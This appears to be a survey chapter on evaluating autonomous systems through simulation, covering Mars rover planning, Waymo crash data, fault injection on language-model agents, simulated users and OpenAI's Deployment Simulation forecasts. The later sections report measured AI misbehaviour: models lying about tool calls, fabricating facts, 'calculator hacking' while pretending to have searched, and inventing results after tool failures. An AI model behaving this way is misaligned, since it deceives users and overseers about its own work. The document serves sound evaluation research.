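Claude planned a route for the Perseverance rover on Mars by examining images and slope data from orbit and joining ten-metre segments into a path, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It then criticised and revised the route and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. JPL ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions. The rover drove 210 metres on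 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

The rover also had some protection while driving. An animation published with *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) shows it evaluating several possible paths between Claude's waypoints.

Simulation was easier here than in the flight programmes because the simulator had to be accurate for only one vehicle on one mapped route, and JPL already used it every day. The engineers didn't need to know how Claude chose the route or how it would perform elsewhere, because a plan that failed the check would not be sent to the vehicle. Showing that Claude plans safe routes in general would require many more drives over varied terrain. With only two successes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 78 per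 cent.

The check still depends on how accurately the terrain is simulated. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, became stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. R&D World cites that loss as one reason for JPL's caution. If a simulator modelled such soil as firm, a route across it would pass the check. Repeated attempts would also bring back the optimisation bias described above. A planner that kept revising rejected routes until one passed would be more likely to find a route that passed because of a simulator error.

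### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has far more real-world evidence than any of these programmes, but it also relies heavily on simulation. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and avoided 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such reconstructions test the software on dangers that people have already met, but they can't reveal new kinds of mistake that only an automated car would make.

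Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles on real roads up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads. The mileage is enough to compare injury crashes, but it is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer.

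Unusual conditions have still caused problems. On 20 December 2025 a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind.

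In 2026, according to Fortune, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted.

These incidents are compatible with the 82 per cent figure because the average weights each condition by its mileage. Suppose Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes in ordinary conditions for every 100 that human drivers would have. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 is highly unusual, and on those miles the cars crash 100 times as often as human drivers normally do. The total rises from 18 to about 18.1, so the reduction falls only from 82 to 81.9 per cent. The average also leaves out harm that doesn't involve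 a crash, such as a stopped car blocking a fire engine.

A power failure also affects many cars at once, which a rate per mile does not show. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. About eight staff could handle the average load. If an outage makes requests ten times as frequent, Waymo would need more than 80. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic signal could pass every time and still miss this failure, because it would leave out the other cars and the staff who answer requests.

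## Fault-injection experiments on language-model agents

A software agent has to cope when a service it relies on fails, as Waymo's cars did when traffic lights failed. Since 2025, several research groups have injected such failures to test agents. Their results suggest that agents usually notice an error message but often accept a wrong reply that looks normal.

### Where faults enter an agent's loop

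The software around an agent sends the user's request and the conversation so far to the language model, runs any tool the model calls, adds the reply to the conversation, and repeats the cycle. Faults can enter through the request, the model service, the tools, the agent's memory, or messages from other agents.

Users word the same request in many ways. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, imitated this by swapping synonyms, adding irrelevant details and correcting the request partway through. The service that runs the model can return an error, nothing or only the start of an answer. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model and injects such faults. Most experiments instead alter the replies from the agent's tools, as Iannillo (2025) did in an early example, *ChaosLLM*.

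An agent may also read a wrong or outdated note from its memory, but none of the main experiments below corrupts memory. When several agents work together, their messages can arrive late, incomplete or not at all. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults of this kind, and *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also rerouted messages.

### One booking, three faults

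One task in ReliabilityBench is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The database contains two flights, BA-200 at 500 and AA-500 at 300, so the agent should book AA-500. The agent can search for flights, hold one, confirm a booking and read the itinerary.

Suppose the confirmation request times out. The airline may have made the booking even though the reply was lost, so retrying could book Bob twice, but assuming success could leave him without a seat. A correct agent first reads the itinerary. If the booking is missing, it can retry, preferably with the same request identifier so that the airline ignores a duplicate. If it can't find out what happened, it should tell the user that it doesn't know.

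Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that enforces these precautions. Xu crashed the software around an agent or replayed its requests, and kept a separate log of what the target system did. With every safeguard on, none of 200 cases produced a repeated action, compared with 117 of 200 in each simpler version. When Xu removed the check on the target system and kept the identifiers, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh of the simplest version's. Xu used recorded model responses, so the results apply to the surrounding software and not to the model's judgement.

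Suppose the search returns incomplete results. If AA-500 appears without a price, the agent should notice the gap and search again instead of guessing the fare. If the list ends after BA-200, the reply looks complete, and the agent will book the more expensive flight unless the reply includes a way to detect the omission, such as the number of results.

Finally, suppose the search wrongly gives AA-500's price as 600. This is a believable fare, and it makes BA-200 look cheaper. An agent with access to a second source could compare the two and ask the user about any disagreement before paying. Rechecking the price when placing a hold would not reveal the error, because the agent would hold BA-200, whose price is correct. Without a second source, the agent could not detect the error, so booking BA-200 is reasonable and should not be counted as its mistake. Testers therefore need to record whether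 the agent had any means of detecting each fault.

### First results, with models that are now old

Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and injected five kinds of fault into their tools. Each combination ran three times, for 45 runs per fault and 225 in all. Slow replies did no harm in any run. When a tool never replied, 28 runs exceeded the one-minute limit. Obviously garbled results led to a wrong answer in 7 runs, and slightly altered ones in 24 (the paper's text has 26, but its table adds up to 24). The models were GPT-4, a smaller version of it and o3, all of which OpenAI has since replaced.

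Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are also old, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. The 1,280 runs included 80 for each type of fault. Agents succeeded in 98.75 per cent of runs with timeouts, 97.5 per cent with partial responses and 93.75 per cent with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too quickly. The best and worst of these results differ by only four runs out of 80, which could easily be chance, so they are weak support for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. Rewording the requests had a clearer effect, reducing success from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent.

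The timeout result is also less reassuring than it looks, because ReliabilityBench returns the timeout message instead of running the tool. The action never happens, so a blind retry is always safe. An agent can therefore get full marks even if the same retry could book Bob twice with a real airline, where the first booking may have gone through before the timeout.

### Silent and visible faults

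*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares visible faults, which produce an error message, with silent ones, which produce a reply in the expected format but with wrong or missing content. The study uses ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks, each run once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. Brief faults affect one call, so a retry is enough. Lasting faults affect every call to the tool, so the agent must find another tool or, if there isn't one, stop. The researchers listed every valid route through each task in advance. They attached the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent called first, so an agent could not avoid it by luck.

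They measured how often agents completed the task, how often they recovered after a fault, and how many unnecessary tool calls they made. They tested nine models with a standard prompt, and again with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. The table shows the average recovery rate with the warning, and two models' task success without and with it.

| Fault | Average recovery, with warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, task success | Gemini 3.1 Pro, task success |
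| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 77.0% | 71.3% |
| Visible, brief | 81% | 49.0%, then 75.5% | 59.8%, then 65.3% |
| Visible, lasting | 38% | 27.0%, then 39.5% | 30.0%, then 42.5% |
| Silent, brief | 28% | 5.8%, then 27.8% | 6.8%, then 43.3% |
| Silent, lasting | 18% | 6.0%, then 25.3% | 9.0%, then 34.0% |

Agents recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often than from visible ones, averaged over brief and lasting faults. An agent could reasonably be expected to catch some of the silent faults, such as a negative number of items in stock.

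Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks. They treated the reply as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message, 58.8 per cent of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8 per cent of trials with no injected fault, partly because the environments produced genuine errors. Error messages therefore raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points over the fault-free baseline, and wrong values raised it by 32. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern, with agents passing about nine in ten tests when a tool failed to run properly and fewer than half when it returned poor data.

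It is less clear how much a warning helps. In ToolMaze it made a large difference, particularly for Gemini, but Kraishan found that asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result did not improve detection. ToolMaze's warning also told agents how to recover, which may partly explain why it helped more.

Agents can also be too suspicious of their tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) injects no faults. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a working tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised, and the model is supposed to use the tool's value. The other 250 tasks need no tool. Grok 4.3 did best of the 19 models, using the tool correctly in 86.3 per cent of the tasks that required it. It failed mostly by not calling the tool, and ignored the returned value in only 1.7 per cent of the tasks that required one. An agent that trusts unexpected values therefore does well on ToolFailBench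 but badly on silent-fault tests. It can do well on both only if the wrong values in the silent-fault tests give it some reason for doubt beyond being unexpected.

Of these experiments, ToolMaze tested the most recent leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of these models have since released successors that none of the studies tested, so current agents may recover more often than these figures suggest.

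### Whether truncated responses do more harm than crashes

AgentChaos provides 65 fault configurations, which combine six basic faults with different targets and timings. It applies them to five agent systems running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8, and measures the drop in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. With Claude, on one set of programming tasks, the share fell by 49 percentage points for the MapCoder system and by 18 to 24 points for three other systems.

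The developers report that truncation, which cut the model's response to 30 per cent of its length, was the most harmful basic fault. The systems detected errors and timeouts, which looked more severe, and retried, but a truncated or empty response could pass to the next step as if it were complete. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose, and diagnostic methods identified it only 4.3 per cent of the time. Diagnosis is difficult in general. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-pro picked the right fault type out of ten in 24.8 per cent of cases.

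Other evidence supports the explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7 per cent of the failures they could fully trace gave no immediate warning, rising to 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing. Yet the ranking of faults by harm depends on the software around the model. In ChaosLLM, which had no way to abandon a stuck tool, hangs spoiled slightly more runs than subtle errors did. In ReliabilityBench, partial responses did no more measurable harm than rate limits.

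A plausible rule is that a fault does the most harm when the next step can use the damaged reply without producing an error. Harm does not simply increase as faults become less obvious. The project's documentation describes wrong or malformed values as "the most dangerous in practice", but AgentChaos also reports that garbled characters, which it classes among them, lowered scores by less than 7 points.

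The comparison also counts both a crashed agent and one that confidently returns a wrong answer as failures. The difference matters for safety because the wrong answer is more likely to mislead someone. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes a related criticism of ordinary benchmarks, which give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score when neither contains the right answer.

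The arrangement of the agents also affected the results. MapCoder passes work along a line from planner to coder to debugger, and a single early fault reduced its success by up to 84 points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, success under communication faults was 53 per cent for a flat arrangement but about 3 per cent for sequential and hierarchical ones, mainly because receiving agents in the flat arrangement could still get the missing evidence by another route. In AgentChaos's figures, MapCoder did worst with every model, but the debate-based system MAD came second worst with Claude and was the most robust with GPT-5.2. This contradicts the paper's claim that the four coding systems rank identically with every model.

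### Methods that transfer from conventional software

Agents have clear boundaries where testers can inject faults. For example, a small program can sit between an agent and its tools and change the tools' replies without changing the agent's code. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a system that marks each injected fault in the same log it keeps for ordinary runs, so testers can trace what happened next.

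Fault-free runs are also useful for comparison. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran 25 tasks with two open models and three software frameworks. They compared runs without the fault injector, runs where the injector passed every reply through unchanged, and runs with faults. The injector alone made no detectable difference, while faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

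Testers still need to check that each fault reached the agent, as the Delta-4 researchers did with their chips. In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault reached the agent. When those runs are left out, the score falls by 67 per cent instead of 60. ChaosLLM had the same problem. Every run that succeeded despite a hanging tool did so because the agent never called that tool.

Measures of recovery also transfer to agents if testers attribute them to the whole system. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) changed only how the software around the model presented errors. For each error it recognised, the software added a message that repeated the error and advised the model to retry, correct the call or stop. This raised success on ToolMaze's visible faults by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but made no measurable difference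 on Kraishan's tasks.

### Variation between runs, final states and graders

Agents vary between identical runs, so a difference between a run with a fault and a fault-free run may not be an effect of the fault. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. When a tool was missing, clearly fewer runs (39.9 per cent) matched the fault-free state. The effects of the other faults, including silent corruption, were too small to separate from ordinary variation. Detecting a fall from 63 to 58 per cent with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,500 independent runs in each condition, roughly four times as many as Kraishan made.

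The table shows how often each study repeated the same case and the approximate 95 per cent margin of error for its sample. The margins are calculated as if runs were independent, so they are too narrow where a study reused a few tasks.

| Study | Runs per case | Approximate precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iannillo, ChaosLLM | 3 | ±15 points for one fault type, with all models combined |
| Gupta, ReliabilityBench | 2 | ±6 points for one fault type |
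| AgentChaos | Not stated on the project page | Unknown |
| Zhu and colleagues, ToolMaze | Apparently 1 | ±5 points for one model and fault type |
| Soni, ToolFailBench | 1 | ±3 points for one model |
| Kraishan | 2 | ±5 points for noticing silent faults |
| Iannillo and colleagues | 3 | ±0.4 on the fall of 4.85 points in task score |

ToolMaze's success rates are all multiples of 0.25 per cent, which is consistent with one run on each of 400 tasks. Even with two runs per task, an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would pass both about half the time. By the 3/n rule, 400 runs without a harmful action would only put the probability of one below about 0.75 per cent.

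Another difficulty is that several final states may be acceptable. Kraishan counted a run as recovered only if every recorded part of the final state matched the fault-free run, which penalises an agent that reaches a different but equally good result. ReliabilityBench checks only the facts that matter, which in Bob's case means checking that AA-500 has a confirmed reservation in his name. This allows any route to the goal, but it would pass an agent that had also booked BA-200. ToolMaze avoids some of these problems by listing the valid routes, which it could do only because it built its tasks from a fixed set of tools.

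Where no program can check the result, researchers often ask another language model to grade it. In 92 trials, Kraishan's grader and a human agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether the agent had noticed a problem. In ToolFailBench, adding two model graders to a fixed set of rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 7.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between first and eighth place. Iannillo and colleagues had a model grade each run five times and took the median, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias. One agent scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task although it did its unit conversions from memory, with no evidence from the tools it was supposed to use.

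### Unknown fault frequencies

Fault-handling coverage weights each fault by how often it occurs in service, and nobody has published those frequencies for agents. Gupta chose the weights by hand. AgentChaos averages across its fault configurations, so the result depends partly on which ones its developers included.

Iannillo and colleagues came closest to using field data. They examined 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools, and used a language model to classify the failures. In the resulting mix of faults, about 71 per cent were explicit errors, 19 per cent were silent errors in content, and the rest were delays or missing replies. About 91 per cent of the faults were permanent. They warn that these are not "operational failure rates", because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears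 on the next attempt.

The weight given to each kind of fault can change the conclusion. If 90 per cent of real faults are visible and brief, and the other three kinds in ToolMaze share the remainder equally, the average recovery rates with a warning give an overall rate of 76 per cent. If 90 per cent are visible and lasting instead, the overall rate for the same agents falls to 39 per cent. Companies that run agents could count timeouts and error messages in their logs, but to estimate how often silent faults occur, they would have to check a sample of normal-looking replies against another source.

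## Measured differences between simulated and real use of AI agents

A fault-injection result is useful only if the agent would behave in much the same way outside the test. Li and colleagues surveyed agent environments and found well-established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but little research on how faithfully it represents reality. Several studies have since measured some of the differences between simulated and real use.

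### The gap and its four parts

The sim-to-real gap is the value of a measure in simulation minus the value of the same measure in reality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow this definition from robotics. For an agent π and a measure ψ, it is

G(π) = ψ(π in simulation) − ψ(π in reality)

If an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks in simulation and 70 per cent in real use, the gap is 10 percentage points. For a failure rate, a negative gap is dangerous, because the agent fails more often in real use than in simulation. The quantity d in the limit after n clean runs is this gap, apart from its sign, for the conditions that the simulator covers.

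Subtracting the real rate of a rare failure from the simulated rate can make the gap look trivial. If a failure occurs twice in 100,000 simulated tasks and 40 times in 100,000 real ones, the difference is only −0.038 percentage points, but the simulation underestimates the rate by a factor of 20. The ratio of the two rates is a better measure for rare failures.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources, which follow the order of events in an agent's work.

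| Source | Typical simulation | Real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Requests are in tidy English | Users make typing errors or write in other languages |
| Actions | Each tool has a distinct purpose | Tools overlap, and two may have the same name |
| Consequences | Every tool call works at once | Calls time out or return only part of the data |
| Scoring | Only a correct result counts | Users also care about delay and cost |

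Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure the four parts. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same division to alter 199 single-request tasks in 22 ways. Each alteration came from a problem that programmers had reported in real software or an earlier study had documented. Across 21 models, noisy observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and confusing sets of tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Failed tool calls lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about the tools' speed or cost lowered it by about 40.

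These figures don't show how much each source contributes to the gap in real use. In the tests of failed calls, the first call failed every time. If the first call failed in one real task out of 1,000, a 30-point loss on those tasks would lower average accuracy by 0.03 points. The change classed under scoring could just as well be classed as a change in the agent's observations, because the researchers changed the tool descriptions that the agent reads. Most of the models were small, and the only closed one, OpenAI's o4-mini, is now old.

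The same researchers tried domain randomisation, the method that helped some robots move from simulation to reality, by training a small model on altered requests and tool lists. This reduced the accuracy it lost to failed calls from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although no calls had failed during training. In 34 per cent of the failed-call tests it did not pass, the model had stopped without making another call, compared with 47 per cent for the version trained on clean data.

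### Tool calls in other languages

Typing errors and rewording did little damage in those tests, but a change of language is also a change in observations, and it does far more. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, translated the requests in a standard English test of tool calling and left the tools in English. Liu and colleagues give these error rates from the study:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
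| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the added errors occurred because the models copied words from the request into the tool call without translating them. If someone asks in Chinese for the weather in New York, the model may choose the right weather tool but give it the city's name in Chinese characters, when the tool expects English. To separate these errors from misunderstandings, Luo and colleagues also translated everything in the request except the values the tool needed. Errors fell substantially, and some models did as well as in English or better. In Igbo, which has much less training data, the models copied fewer words from the request,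 but misunderstandings made up a larger share of their errors.

Some of the increase may come from the scoring rule, which requires every value in a call to match the expected text exactly. Even in English, rewording the requests raised the error rate substantially, because the values the models supplied no longer matched. A real weather service might accept a city's name in several languages, so a call that fails the test could still work in practice.

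The effect on a product's overall error rate also depends on who uses it. Suppose 30 per cent of GPT-5's requests were in Chinese and the rest in English. Its overall error rate would be 18 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent in an English-only test, but users writing in Chinese would meet errors at more than twice the rate measured in the test.

Luo and colleagues tried several remedies that don't require retraining, such as explicit instructions and translation before or after the call. None brought the models up to their performance in English. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, had more success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct calls. Fine-tuning substantially improved both the language of the values and the share of correct calls.

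### Simulated users compared with people

The language comparison was between two tests. To measure the gap between simulated and real use, researchers have to replace a simulated part with the real thing and keep everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They took 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline and retail customers played by a language model. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers instead, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

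The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching a highest success rate of 77.8 per cent. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

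The simulated customers made the agent's work easier mainly by being clear and cooperative. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a typical example.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

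In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, supplied the name and postcode in full sentences and finished in three turns. A person in the same role typed fragments, gave details only when asked, and took eight turns.

In another conversation, the agent had the wrong airline reservation. The person refused to confirm the change and repeated that the reservation was wrong. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. A simulated customer like this would make the conversation smoother than a real one, but it would also approve mistakes that a real customer might stop. Testers therefore can't assume that an agreeable simulated user always makes an agent look safer than it is.

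A simulator can also sound unlike a person and still produce realistic success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the difference in the agent's success rate between simulated and real customers across the bands. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-4o might therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who needs only a success rate, but not for someone studying how an agent handles an angry customer.

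In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can cancel in an overall score. For example, if an agent scores 30 per cent on hard tasks and 80 per cent on moderate ones in simulation, but 40 and 70 per cent with people, an equal mix of the tasks gives 55 per cent in both settings, even though each simulated score is wrong by 10 points.

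In that study, the choice of model for the simulated user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reorder agents of similar ability. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the customers to rate the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-step scale for how humanlike the agent was, and by 0.83 points on a five-step scale for willingness to use it again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

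τ-bench's own scoring program, which compares the final database with the expected one, often disagreed with the customers too. People judged the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program had failed. They judged 33 per cent of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

It isn't obvious whether the program's verdict or the customer's is better. The program accepts only one outcome, and some of τ-bench's expected outcomes are known to be faulty. But a customer who is pleased with a refund can't see that the agent also changed somebody else's order, whereas a database check can detect it. Tests for harm therefore need the database check, even where customers' opinions measure service better.

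The researchers found it difficult to make a simulator more realistic by instructing it. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and the success rates also moved further from the human ones.

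The people in this study were also playing the part of customers, with no money or travel plans at stake. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people. The gap between simulated users and real customers could therefore be larger than the researchers measured.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

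*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI uses before releasing a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The method reuses what real users wrote instead of inventing users.

The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model then grades the responses for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast of that kind's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the rates.

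The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information first. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or responses to vulnerable users, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

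The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and, on 20 April, after the release, registered the new forecasts that were later scored. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with an existing OpenAI test of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which covered nine of the categories. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned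 extremist content, where they gave a failure rate of 0.0 per cent before and after each release and so did not indicate a direction.

Forecasts based on Deployment Simulation were right in 20 of the 27 cases, and those based on the difficult prompts were right in 16. These totals are a better guide to how useful the forecasts would be than the results for only the rates that changed by a factor of 1.5, because a developer can't know before a release which rates those will be.

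Deployment Simulation's estimates of behaviour rates were typically close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 15 or 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did not beat the simplest alternative, assuming that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

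| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

When a rate barely changes, the old rate is an excellent forecast and a simulation can only add error. Deployment Simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The average score also gives great weight to errors on common behaviours, and it would have favoured Deployment Simulation if the fabricated facts category had been left out. The old rate can never predict a change, while the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4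 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

### Why the largest errors came from the replay environment

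A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs technically from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, now on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations)

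In the first ratio, the model and the users' requests are the same on both sides, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, and only the conversations differ.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools may also have contributed, because web pages change and a replayed search may not return what the original did.

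The two ratios can also offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right, but the next one may be wrong because the errors may not cancel again.

This is fairly good news for developers, who have more control over their own software than over what users ask. They can also look for environment errors before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the results with its record in real use. But all four models were similar and served much the same product. A release that gave users a major new ability could change their requests far more than the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did.

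The choice of past conversations mattered even though these models were similar. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions complicate the comparison. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

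### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use live services is too risky, so testers often have a second language model imitate the tools.

ToolEmu, an early system from 2023, tested AI agents with imitation tools, and its developers asked people to judge whether the failures it found would be failures in real use. Such a review can identify false alarms, but not real failures that the imitation tools never triggered.

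Williams and colleagues built a more elaborate tool simulator and tried it on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had four aids:

- the original record, so that it could repeat the real reply when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that needed no outside service
- a searchable collection of calls and replies from other conversations
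- read-only access to network services

In a test of the simulation's realism, GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation ran without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it ran with all of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

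This shows that the simulated work looked real to GPT-5.4, but not that the simulated consequences were correct. Suppose an agent sends a command to delete old customer records from a company's database. A simulated reply that three records were deleted would look normal, even if the real command would have deleted 3,000. Read-only access to the database doesn't ensure a correct reply, because the simulator still can't carry out the deletion to check the result. The EnvSimBench experiments found the same weakness in simpler settings.

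The test is also insensitive to rare events. If one piece of work in 1,000 includes a dangerous command, and GPT-5.4 identifies the simulation in every such case, the simulator's win rate falls only from 50 to 49.95 per cent. The simulator is likely to be least accurate when the new model does something the old one never did, such as misbehaving in a new way, because the original record is then of little help. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself.

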